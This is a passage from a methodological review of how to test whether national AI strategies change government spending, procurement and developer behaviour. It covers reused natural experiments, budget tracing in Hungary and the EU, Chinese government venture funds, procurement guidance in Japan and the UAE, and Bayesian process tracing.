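*Unlocking Green Growth* acknowledges most of this. It describes the zones as a combination of infrastructure investment, subsidies and institutional reform, and presents its estimate as the effect of the whole package. This is a sensible reading, and the estimate could help a government deciding whether to create similar zones. However, it can't show how much the pilot zone title would have achieved without the money.

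### One experiment, many outcomes

A natural experiment is a policy that applies to some people or firms and not others, as a treatment in an experiment would. Good ones are rare, so researchers reuse them. Zhai and Huang's *How does artificial intelligence affect the environmental performance of enterprises?* also uses the development zones, and *Urban Digital Intelligence Development and Corporate New Quality Productive Forces* uses them to study Luo and Wu's subject at the company level. Cui's *How AI Application Empowers Corporate Green Transformation* and *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* use the application zones as natural experiments.

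The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. If a policy has no effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. For *S* independent tests at level *α*, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − (1 − *α*)^*S*

If the policy had no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false positive. This applies even when different teams run the tests, since all of them measure effects of the same policy.

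Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues studied this problem in finance in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2022). They tested 293 real measures of American companies against fictional laws that different states adopted at random dates. About 8% of the tests showed a significant effect, instead of the expected 5%. At that rate, 20 independent tests would have an 81% chance of at least one false positive. When the researchers gave the laws real effects on ten of the measures, the tests detected those ten effects and about 25 false ones.

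The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result needs a *p*-value below 0.25%. It ignores how the tests are related, so it misses many real effects when outcomes move together, as green patents and green efficiency surely do. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to estimate how large the results could be by chance, given how the outcomes are related. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method instead limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. Heath and colleagues found that the last two worked about equally well.

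They also give a rule of thumb based on the *t*-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A single test normally needs a *t*-statistic of about 2. After five earlier findings from the same experiment, a new one should reach 2.5, and after 20 it should reach 3. The researchers applied their corrections to earlier studies of American laws that made corporate takeovers harder. Of the 114 outcomes in those studies, 73 had been significant, and only 28 remained so.

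Heath and colleagues' cut-offs can be applied to the pilot zones, although their study didn't examine them. The studies named here cover 13 outcomes, and the green-patent paper cites two more, on carbon performance and on ratings of environmental and social conduct. All 15 can reasonably be counted together because the two programmes share most of their cities. The cut-offs for staggered policies are 2.77 for the tenth outcome and 2.99 for the twentieth, so a new study of a sixteenth outcome should have a *t*-statistic of nearly 2.9. The green-patent paper's reported result for matched firms is significant at the 10% level, which requires only about 1.65.

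The count of 15 is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out tests that researchers ran and never published. But chance is probably not the main problem. It should produce false findings of harm about as often as false findings of improvement, and the seven studies described earlier, along with Zhai and Huang's, all report improvements. Either the package of support helped firms, or the studies share a bias, such as a preference for publishing good news or a failure to allow for the pilot cities' head start. Corrections for multiple testing don't remove a shared bias. If firms in AI-rich cities were pulling ahead anyway, an estimate could be wrong even with a *t*-statistic of 5.

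### From the zones to the national plan

The zones are a means of implementing the 2017 plan, and the science ministry presented its guidelines for them as a way of carrying the plan out. Attributing the zones' effects to the plan would require evidence that the ministry wouldn't have created them without it. China already had a long tradition of testing policies in selected cities, so the ministry might have created the zones anyway. None of these studies investigates whether it would have.

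The design also excludes most of any effect the plan itself had. The plan applied to the whole country, so firms in the comparison cities had seen the same signal of official favour. The studies therefore measure only the additional effect of designating a city as a pilot zone.

Even a reliable estimate might not apply outside China. A Chinese ministry can tell local governments to put money into a zone, require a report every December and evaluate the results. A federal ministry in Canada or Germany has much less influence over city budgets, so naming a city a pilot zone there could bring it far less money. The evidence from the zones is most relevant to governments that plan to attach comparable funding and supervision to their strategies.

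## Do strategies change what governments fund and buy?

China's pilot cities received a title and extra money together, so studies of them can't show what effect a strategy document has without funding. Another approach is to test whether a strategy changes what the government funds and buys. If it doesn't, developers may still respond to the strategy as a signal, but they won't get new grants, investment or orders because of it.

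### Tracing money from a goal to a payment

Budget tracing means working through a strategy goal by goal, in four steps:

1. List the goals, with their deadlines and any promised amounts.
2. Match each goal to a budget line, grant programme or tender that could pay for it.
3. Separate new money from relabelled money, which the government had already committed before the strategy or for another purpose.
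4. Check how much the government actually paid, and to whom.

Suppose a strategy promises €100 million for AI laboratories, and the budget includes the full amount. If €70 million of that belongs to a grant programme that began two years earlier, and the government pays out only €20 million of the rest, the strategy can account for at most €20 million. Its effect may be smaller still, since the government might have funded the laboratories anyway, or cut other research grants to pay for them.

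### Hungary's 22 goals

In *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (2025), Ferenczy, a student in Budapest, looked for funding behind the goals in Hungary's 2020 AI strategy, using public records and interviews with two people close to the policy. Ferenczy assessed 22 of the strategy's 71 goals, choosing from the more specific and measurable ones. Eleven had a published funding amount, nine had none, and the government had apparently merged the other two into similar goals.

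The amounts add up to about €4.65 billion, which Ferenczy describes as public investment. Three projects make up 98% of it.

| Goal in the strategy | Amount counted | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart electricity grids | €2.56 billion | Seven sums for power networks, more than half of them investment by the energy company E.ON |
| A "data wallet" through which citizens control their personal data | €1.80 billion | A whole programme for digital public services until 2029, plus €2.5 million for the wallet |
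| A rating system for health apps | €160 million | Digitisation of the health sector |
| Eight other goals | €124 million | Laboratories, supercomputers, test sites, start-up centres and smaller projects |

The published details suggest that most of the €4.65 billion has little to do with the strategy. E.ON's €1.39 billion is the company's own investment, and part of it will replace old power lines. The grid total also counts a €102 million EU grant twice, once by itself and once in the €291 million budget of the project it supports. Ferenczy found no sign that the rating system for health apps exists, so the €160 million paid for other things.

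Some of the smaller amounts have the same problem. The strategy called for model farms to become test sites for AI, but €29 million of the money counted for test sites went to an irrigation project at a stud farm. The career-advice goal is credited with €2.5 million from an EU-funded project whose code ends in "17", which suggests a call for proposals from 2017, three years before the strategy. The resulting tool matches pupils with careers by fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning.

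Leaving out the grids, the health programme, the irrigation, the career tool and everything in the digital programme except the wallet reduces the total to about €95 million. Subtracting the private half of a medical research project's funding, about €2 million, leaves about €93 million, or 2% of the original figure. This is a low estimate, because some of the health and digital money surely paid for AI, and goals without a published amount may also have cost money. The government's chatbot, MIA, has handled nearly a million enquiries since 2021, but Ferenczy found no figure for its cost.

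The National Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence is one of the easier goals to trace. It received about €23 million, which went to a group of institutions led by the computer science institute SZTAKI, and its 41 publications are listed. The strategy's target for setting up the group was the end of 2020, but the government did not announce the call for funding until December 2021. The call offered about €180 million for national laboratories in general, so the government might well have funded one for AI without the strategy.

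Ferenczy mostly reports budgets and allocations, so it is unclear how much of even the €93 million the government has paid out. The strategy called for regular reviews, which could have shown this, but the government had published none by February 2025.

### An audit of the EU's AI plans

Official auditors can see records that a student can't. The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021, its counterpart to a national strategy. The plans committed the European Commission to raise its own AI funding to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

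The auditors found that the Commission generally increased its spending on AI research. But it later underspent by €600 million because Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, started late, in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The AI plans were in force throughout, so spending evidently depended on the research programme's timetable. The plans may still have raised the share of each programme that went to AI.

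The plans were also meant to attract private money. The audit found that private co-financing of AI projects was generally about the same as for other projects in Horizon 2020, the previous research programme. If the plans had made companies more willing to invest alongside the EU, AI projects should have attracted more private money than the others. The comparison is rough, since AI projects may differ in other ways, such as how many universities take part.

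The European Court of Auditors could say much less about spending outside the EU's own budget. The plans set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment across the EU, but did not make clear how much each member state would contribute. The auditors also found that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, so outside researchers are unlikely to be able to trace the money.

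### Public and private investors in China

Governments can also fund AI by buying shares in companies. In China, national and local governments run venture capital funds, which invest in young companies in the hope that a few will grow quickly. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the investments of 1,863 government funds from 2000 to 2023 with those of private funds.

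The researchers had to trace the government money because 73% of it went into other funds rather than directly into companies that make something. They used company ownership records to follow it through as many as four layers, until they could link more than 90% of it to such companies. They identified AI companies by searching official business descriptions for terms like "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data".

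About 1.4 million registered companies matched these terms, and 9,623 of them received government investment, worth $184 billion in total. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, says the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, which is about 145 times the number that received it.

Government and private funds put similar shares of their money into AI, 23% and 21%, but chose different companies. Private funds concentrated their investments in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds spread theirs more evenly. Before receiving any investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much AI software as companies backed by government funds.

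Afterwards, the software output of government-backed companies grew by around 500%, faster than that of privately backed companies, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total. A company that starts small can grow by a larger percentage while adding fewer programs. For example, a company that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many programs.

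### Private money follows public money

Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also received private investment, and the government invested first in about 71% of these. Beraja and colleagues interpret government investment as a signal to private investors, who can't easily tell which companies will benefit from future policy and so learn from the government's choices.

Two other findings fit this interpretation. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, so the choice seems to matter more than the money. This difference was larger for companies that had produced little software, where investors had less other information about them.

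But the 71% doesn't show that public money caused private investment, because private money could follow public money without being influenced by it. Suppose the city's fund hears about a university team's new speech-recognition company in March and invests. A private fund finds the company in September and invests too, as it would have done without the city's investment.

The 71% also describes only companies that received both kinds of money. Another 5,508 received government investment and no private investment. By these figures, private investors later funded roughly 35% of the companies in which the government was the first or only investor. Some of the others may have been too young to have attracted private money by 2023. To judge whether 35% is high, a researcher would need to know how often private funds invest in equally promising companies without government backing. Beraja and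 colleagues compared government-backed companies with the other AI firms in the register and found that those with direct investment from their home region's government were substantially more likely to attract private money. But most of the other firms probably never looked for venture capital.

The difference between direct and indirect investment has another explanation. Officials who pick a company probably know more about it than officials who hand money to another fund, so their direct choices may be better companies, which private investors would have found anyway. Beraja and colleagues say that they can't determine how governments identify promising firms, and that private investors may also value a company's government connections, including for corrupt reasons.

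*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to a causal test. In 2014, China amended its Budget Law, making it harder for local governments to subsidize companies. Many turned to venture funds instead, and cities that had paid the most subsidies relative to the size of their economies had the most to replace. The paper therefore compares high-subsidy and low-subsidy cities from 2009 to 2021, using a version of difference-in-differences in which the reform affects every city, but to different degrees.

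Before the change, government investment had followed similar trends in both kinds of city. Afterwards, a city with 1% higher earlier subsidies had about 0.38% more government investments and 0.35% more private ones. Because the law applied to the whole country, the result doesn't depend on officials picking good companies. However, the law also reduced subsidies, which gave companies in the affected cities a separate reason to look for private investors. The 0.35% may combine this effect with private investment that followed government funds.

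The Budget Law, which caused the boom in government funds, is binding, has nothing to do with AI, and came three years before the 2017 AI plan. Local governments created an average of 238 new funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year from 2019. So the plan didn't start the boom, though it may have steered some of the money towards AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether AI's share of government investment rose faster after July 2017 than its share of private investment. Neither study does this, but Beraja and colleagues describe government investment in AI as growing steadily from 2015, which doesn't suggest a jump in 2017.

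### How a guideline reaches suppliers through tenders

Governments also influence developers by buying from them. A purchasing guideline is non-binding, but its requirements can become enforceable once officials write them into a contract.

Japan's Digital Agency, which oversees the government's use of technology, publishes *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), which includes a tool for identifying high-risk projects. The executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society approved the second version in June. That version took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI* (2026). The first version dates from May 2025, and each ministry has since appointed a Chief AI Officer, according to the OECD.

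In *23rd Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2026), the agency lists the guideline's annexes, which include one check sheet for procurement and another for contracts. Staff can use the first to decide what to ask of bidders, and a company that can't meet the requirements risks losing the tender. The winner's promises then become part of the contract, so the ministry can enforce them, even though nobody could take the company to court for ignoring the guideline itself.

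*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) analysed rules and guidance on general-purpose AI from 19 countries and the EU. It found that Japan's check sheets require suppliers to test their systems, which must pass one check before release and another after a major update to the underlying model. These requirements apply only to companies that sell to the government.

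Schwab and colleagues also interviewed an expert on Japan, who said that those who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The example was telecommunications, where the government had screened suppliers on national-security grounds by issuing guidance that named no company but that its target understood. This is useful evidence about how Japanese business works, but it is one person's account, and the example isn't about AI. It doesn't show that any supplier has changed an AI system because of the 2025 or 2026 guideline.

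A supplier can meet a government's purchasing requirements without the AI developer changing anything. Ministries often buy chatbots from IT companies that build on another firm's model, and the IT company can test the chatbot and fill in the forms itself. Schwab and colleagues discuss a similar argument about the EU's rules, that a firm can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market.

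### Guidance from a regulator that grants licences

In the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, the buyers are banks. On 23 February 2026, the country's central bank (CBUAE, 2026) issued a guidance note on consumer protection and the responsible use of AI by licensed financial institutions. Its provisions include a yearly cybersecurity review of outside AI providers by qualified external parties. A developer that sells to an Emirati bank may therefore have to open its systems to a reviewer, although the central bank has no authority over the developer.

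The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) says the note is not legally binding but clearly signals what supervisors expect. An expert who reviewed the findings of Schwab and colleagues said it works as binding law in practice, because a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. This is plausible, since banks deal with their regulator constantly and can't operate without its approval. But the note is less than a year old, and neither source reports a bank that lost its licence, or a developer that changed its product, because of it.

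Schwab and colleagues classified a recommendation as "enforceable soft law" if the body that issued it had enforcement powers. By this definition, four financial-sector documents, including the Emirati note, contain 15 of the 55 enforceable recommendations in the collection. The label depends on the regulator's powers, so it would apply even if every bank had ignored the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their method records legal form, and that they learned only through experts that practice differed from it.

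They also report that behaviour did change in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry at first resisted, but according to an expert they interviewed, chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The recommendation may be the reason, or chatbot suppliers may instead have added the label for customers in many countries at once. Comparing Chilean websites with similar ones in Peru or Colombia would help distinguish these explanations.

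In both Japan and the UAE, the evidence is good for the middle of the chain and poor at the ends:

| Link | Japan's purchasing guideline | The UAE central bank's note |
|---|---|---|
| The national AI strategy led to the document | Assumed. The Digital Agency attributes the revision to new technology, wider use and policy developments in Japan and abroad | Asserted by Hadef & Partners. The central bank presents the note as part of its supervision of banks |
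| The document reaches buyers | Documented, through check sheets and Chief AI Officers | Documented, since it is addressed to licensed institutions |
| Those addressed treat it as an instruction | One interview | One expert reviewer |
| Developers change their systems | Assumed | Assumed |

### Contract notices as data

Governments usually publish a notice when they invite bids for a large contract, and often another when they award it, naming the winner and the price. These notices could provide evidence for the weak links. A researcher would pick out the AI purchases and record the date, buyer, supplier and value of each. The tender documents, where they are public, would show whether the buyer asked for what a strategy or guideline recommends.

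Japan's guideline would suit this approach. Suppose the share of ministries' AI tenders that required safety tests rose from 20% before May 2025 to 60% afterwards, while the share among public buyers that the guideline doesn't cover rose from 20% to 35%. The difference-in-differences estimate of the guideline's effect would be the ministries' 40-point rise minus the other buyers' 15-point rise, or 25 percentage points. If the other buyers had copied the ministries' check sheets, the true effect would be larger.

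This would show only that ministries had changed what they asked for. To learn whether developers had responded, the researcher could use the award notices to identify the winning companies and trace whose models they used. If those developers began publishing test results, or retesting after major updates, sooner than similar developers with no Japanese government customers, purchasing would be a likely reason.

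Beraja and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by some of the same researchers, which found that the Chinese government's purchases of facial-recognition AI played an important role in stimulating innovation. Beraja and colleagues also put the government's purchases of all kinds of AI at $5.6 billion a year. These studies examine how purchases affect developers, but they don't test whether the 2017 plan, or any other strategy, led the police and other agencies to buy more. No published study appears to have used contract notices to test this.

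Such a study would face the relabelling problem again. After ChatGPT's release, suppliers had good reason to describe ordinary software as AI, so a count of contracts that mention AI would have risen even if ministries had bought the same products as before. Counts can also be too low, because a large IT contract may include an AI system that the notice never mentions, and security agencies keep some purchases secret. Researchers could reduce the relabelling problem by classifying each purchase by what the system does, such as recognising faces or answering questions, and applying the same definition to contracts from before and after the strategy.

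## How does process tracing test whether a document caused a decision?

Researchers often want to explain a single decision. For example, a national strategy might recommend that laboratories test every model before release, and a few months later a laboratory might adopt that rule. Difference-in-differences needs many decisions, so researchers can use process tracing instead. They look within the case for evidence of who knew what, when they knew it and what they did next. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", chosen and analysed in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses.

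In *Process Tracing Methods*, Beach and Pedersen distinguish three versions of process tracing, which test a theory, build a theory, or explain a particular outcome. The laboratory case calls for the theory-testing version because the researcher already suspects a cause. In *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, Punton and Welle discuss an early attempt by evaluators to trace whether a non-binding publication, the Hunger and Nutrition Commitment Index, affected policy in Tanzania.

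### Rival explanations and their traces

The researcher first states the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "Without the strategy, the laboratory would not have adopted the rule that year" is better than the vague "The strategy influenced the laboratory" because it specifies the counterfactual. The researcher then lists the rival explanations and the traces that each would probably have left.

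| Explanation | Traces to expect |
|---|---|
| The strategy caused the rule | Staff discuss the recommendation before anyone drafts the rule |
| Codification: the laboratory already worked this way | Test reports or drafts of the rule that are older than the strategy |
| Anticipation: the laboratory expected a binding law | Lawyers start the work, and their memos cite a bill and its likely date |
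| A customer asked for it | A contract requires the tests, and the rule covers only what that customer buys |

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025), a guide for evaluators, makes describing what happened the first step. Collier also treats careful description as the foundation, since nobody can explain a sequence of events without knowing the situation at each point. For an AI laboratory's decision, this means a dated timeline that starts when the first draft of the strategy leaves the ministry, which may be months before publication.

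### The four tests

Pieces of evidence differ in how much they can prove. Collier sorts them into four tests, adapting a scheme by Andrew Bennett that builds on Stephen Van Evera's work.

A straw in the wind is weak evidence either way. For example, if the laboratory's head of safety attended a consultation meeting on the strategy, influence is slightly more plausible, but many laboratories send people to such meetings and change nothing afterwards.

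A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the claim is true. If the strategy caused the rule, somebody at the laboratory must have known of the recommendation before the decision. If nobody did, the claim is false. Evidence that somebody knew is far from proof, because the laboratory might have read the strategy and ignored it.

A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports a claim if found but hardly weakens it if missing. For example, a board's minutes for May might record that the directors rejected the rule as too expensive, and the minutes for September might record that they adopted it because the government now recommended it. Few boards write down their reasons so fully, so the recommendation could have changed the directors' decision without the minutes showing it.

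A doubly decisive test either confirms or rules out the claim that a strategy caused a decision. It requires evidence that is rarely available, such as a complete log of every reason the laboratory considered at the time. The claim is confirmed if the log gives the strategy as the deciding reason and ruled out if the log never mentions it.

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can belong to different tests depending on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that researchers don't need the categories at all, because evidence supports a claim by degrees. They replace the tests with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

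### Bayes' rule, worked through

The most convenient form of the rule uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

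Suppose that, before looking at any documents, the researcher puts the probability that the strategy caused the testing rule at 30%. This prior probability is equivalent to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. The researcher then finds an internal memo that cites the strategy in support of the rule, and judges that such a memo had a 40% chance of turning up if the strategy caused the rule and a 5% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 24 to 7, which is a probability of 24/31, or about 77%.

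Then the researcher learns that a similar laboratory, in a country without a strategy, adopted the same rule at about the same time. This suggests that something else, such as a shared customer or a new industry habit, may have led to both decisions. The researcher puts the chance of the second laboratory adopting the rule at 30% if the strategy caused the first laboratory's rule and at 70% if it did not, a ratio of 3 to 7. The odds fall to 24/7 × 3/7 = 72/49, and the probability to 72/121, or about 60%. The claim that the strategy caused the rule is still more likely true than false, but its probability was about 77% with the memo alone.

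The rule also shows why the four tests work as they do. The probabilities of finding the evidence in the table below are invented, and every row starts from a prior of 30%.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
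| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The last column is easy to forget. If the researcher had searched the laboratory's files properly and found no memo, the probability should have dropped from 30% to about 21%. If the laboratory had refused access to the files, not finding a memo should have barely changed the probability.

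Fairfield and Charman advise against comparing a claim with its bare negation, as in the 5% estimate above, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the 70% consists of a 40% chance of codification and a 30% chance of anticipation, ignoring the customer. A laboratory that already tested its models might well cite the strategy to make an old habit look responsive, so the chance of the memo under codification could be 8%. A laboratory worried about a coming law would cite the law, so the chance under anticipation could be 1%. The weighted average is still 5%, and the strategy still ends up at 77%, but codification falls to 21% and anticipation to 2%. The researcher would therefore look next for test reports older than the strategy.

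How strongly evidence supports an explanation can depend on which rival explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a 2005 tax reform in Chile, when the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a subsidy that had benefited the rich. They argue that the opposition accepted it because the president had publicly challenged them to support the reform during an election campaign in which inequality was a major issue. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that resistance from the right had ruled out the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times likelier under their explanation than under the rival that Chile's party system encourages consensus, since the party system had been the same when the right refused. They judged it only about twice as likely under their explanation as under another rival, that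 the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

They suggest treating a ratio of about 1,000 as decisive. By that standard the laboratory's memo, at 8, is helpful but no more.

Researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence, but each ratio must account for the evidence already counted. If a researcher then finds an email that merely forwards the memo, multiplying by 8 again would raise the probability from 77% to 96%. The correct ratio is close to 1, because once the memo existed, somebody was likely to forward it whether or not the strategy caused the rule.

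### Who left the evidence, and why

Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in this kind of research. A confession is a person's own account of why they acted. In AI policy, such accounts are problematic because nearly everyone who can give one gains from claiming that the strategy worked. The officials who wrote it want credit and perhaps a larger budget, and a company that hopes for government contracts wants to look cooperative.

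Fairfield and Charman's solution is to count as evidence the fact that a particular person made a claim, rather than the claim itself. Suppose an official who wrote the strategy tells an interviewer that it changed the laboratory's practice. If the official would say so 90% of the time when it was true and perhaps 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 30% prior probability that the strategy changed practice to only 39%. An official's admission that the strategy made no difference is much more informative. If the official would say this 10% of the time when the strategy had worked and 40% of the time when it had not, the ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls from 30% to about 10%.

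Researchers can easily disagree about these judgements. In the Chilean study, a finance ministry official and the former president both credited the president's argument about inequality. Fairfield and Charman considered the informants' incentive to say so, but trusted their knowledge and sincerity and put the ratio at 10, where a more suspicious reader might choose 2.

Written sources have biases of their own:

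- Drafts and version histories are the best evidence of timing, since they show when a phrase first appeared. They rarely show why someone added it, and governments and companies may publish only the final version.
- Consultation replies date from before the final strategy, so they can reveal that a company already tested its models. But a company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to exaggerate what it already does. A reply may also show that the laboratory itself proposed the rule, in which case the influence ran from the developer to the strategy.
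- Minutes give the official reasons for a decision. Whoever writes them usually knows the outcome, and the conversation that settled the matter may have happened in a corridor.
- Internal memos have the advantage that their authors were not writing for the public. Still, an employee who had wanted the rule for years may cite the strategy simply to win the argument. If earlier attempts had failed and this one succeeded, the strategy did have an effect, by supplying the argument that worked.

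Combining sources helps most when they come from people with opposing motives. If a manager who opposed the rule and the official who wrote the strategy both say the strategy changed the decision, shared self-interest is unlikely to explain their agreement. Researchers can use the same approach to study company safety frameworks and the EU's AI Act, both of which exist in several dated versions.

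### Tests stated in advance: the EU and American AI ethics

*International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison, 2024), a working paper from the University of Cologne, uses process tracing to examine whether the EU's approach to AI ethics influenced that of the United States between 2018 and 2023. Harrison analyzed seven EU documents, including the ethics guidelines of April 2019 and the proposed AI Act, and eight American ones, including executive orders and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Harrison later added seven documents from the OECD and from a joint EU–US council on trade and technology. The study examines influence between governments and does not cover developers.

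The paper sets out its tests before its analysis. Its four main hypotheses are the four mechanisms of policy diffusion: pressure, learning, imitation and competition. All four share one hoop test, which requires the American approach to have moved closer to the EU's. Harrison concludes that it did. The executive order of February 2019 put little weight on ethics, while the risk framework of January 2023 listed characteristics of trustworthy AI, all of which except "valid" appear in the EU's definition.

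| Mechanism | Smoking-gun test: the US moves closer to the EU… | What Harrison found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | shortly after EU coercion | No sign of coercion | Rejected |
| Learning | shortly after citing the EU's success | One reference to the EU guidelines, with no claim that they had succeeded | Rejected |
| Imitation | and justifies the change as appropriate | Repeated references to rights and values | Accepted |
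| Competition | shortly after acknowledging the competitive benefits of ethical AI | Repeated references to public trust as a condition for economic gains | Accepted |

Harrison also looked for doubly decisive evidence, in this case a direct American statement that the country had aligned itself with the EU for one of these reasons, but found none.

The evidence for the two accepted mechanisms is weaker than the label "smoking gun" implies. An American document would probably mention human rights, public trust and economic advantage even if its writers had never read an EU document, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. Harrison notes that the United States stressed rights and values "from the beginning", which makes them a poor explanation for a later shift. The shared hoop test is also weak because it can eliminate all four mechanisms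 together but can't help choose between them. Convergence would also pass it if both sides had drawn on the same outside ideas.

In May 2019 the EU and the United States signed the OECD's AI principles. Harrison argues that the EU shaped those principles, based partly on their resemblance to the EU's own guidelines and partly on a white paper in which the European Commission claimed this influence. The Commission, however, benefits from making such a claim.

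Harrison also rejects hypotheses too readily. By Harrison's own definition, failing to find a smoking gun doesn't eliminate a hypothesis, yet Harrison rejects pressure because the documents contain no evidence of it, even though diplomats seldom publish their threats. Harrison acknowledges that relying on documents alone could hide motives, and that learning may have occurred without leaving proof. Readers can identify these problems because the paper states its tests openly. A dated public registration would also have shown that Harrison set the tests before reading the documents.

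### Objections, and how far the replies go

Critics point out that the probabilities are subjective. Nobody can measure the chance that a laboratory would write a given memo, and Fairfield and Charman concede that qualitative researchers have no clear procedure for assigning such numbers. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concludes that the Bayesian version in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in numerous respects, and questions whether it prevents confirmation bias. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply with a much more positive view of the approach. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and that the Bayesian version makes them transparent and more reliable.

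The case for transparency is strong, but a visible guess can still be wrong. A practical response is to ask several people to estimate the ratios independently, without telling them which explanation the researcher favours, and then to report the whole range. Suppose three coders put the memo's ratio at 3, 8 and 15, and readers' priors run from 10% to 50%. Keeping the second laboratory's ratio at 3 to 7, the results are:

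| Prior | Memo ratio of 3 | Memo ratio of 8 | Memo ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 28% | 42% |
| 30% | 36% | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% | 87% |

The estimate of "about 60%" could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 87%, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. If the laboratory had produced minutes with a ratio of 1,000, even the reader who started at 10% would end up at 98%. Fairfield and Charman ran a similar check on the Chilean case and found that a sceptic would remain unconvinced only with an extremely strong prior against their explanation or a far lower opinion of the evidence.

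Small errors in likelihood ratios also multiply when researchers combine clues. Three clues with ratios of 4 raise a 30% prior to 96%, but if the true ratios were 1.2, the result should be 43%. Fairfield and Charman warn that natural scientists trust accumulated weak signals only when they understand the errors well, which social scientists rarely do.

The formula also needs explanations that exclude each other, which is difficult when causes overlap. A strategy and an expected law may both have influenced the laboratory. Fairfield and Charman split the possibilities into a scale, such as "mainly the strategy", "both, but mostly the strategy" and "both about equally". These steps exclude each other in principle, but the evidence will seldom be detailed enough to tell neighbouring ones apart. Applying the formula is also laborious. Their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than the original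 article, which also covered three other cases, so it makes sense to save the arithmetic for the few pieces of evidence that matter most.

A second criticism is that process tracing can rely on convenient evidence. Researchers find only what governments and companies have chosen to keep and release, and they may search harder for evidence of the explanation they prefer. It helps to list the expected evidence beforehand, put equal effort into testing each rival explanation, and record every failed search, but these steps can't recover documents that a company has deleted or never released.

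Finally, a single case may be unusual. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the development research institute IIED, states that the method can reveal how and why a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention". The risk of studying unusual cases is greatest if researchers look only at laboratories that thanked the government for its strategy. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases through a set procedure, such as drawing ten laboratories at random from a list of all those above a certain size, whether or not they adopted the testing rule.

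Suppose six of the ten laboratories adopted the rule, and process tracing gives probabilities of 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% that the strategy was responsible. These add up to 1.65, so the best estimate is that the strategy caused between one and two of the adoptions. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the sum is only as reliable as the six judgements behind it. It also leaves out any laboratory that the strategy discouraged from adopting the rule, perhaps because its managers decided to wait for an official template, so researchers also need to investigate the four that did not adopt it.

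## Have voluntary commitments to governments changed what AI companies do?

In 2023 and 2024, governments persuaded leading AI companies to sign voluntary commitments, which are promises with no penalty for breaking them. These commitments are not national AI strategies, but they offer the best evidence on whether developers follow non-binding texts, because researchers have checked compliance with them more closely than with any other soft law.

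### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

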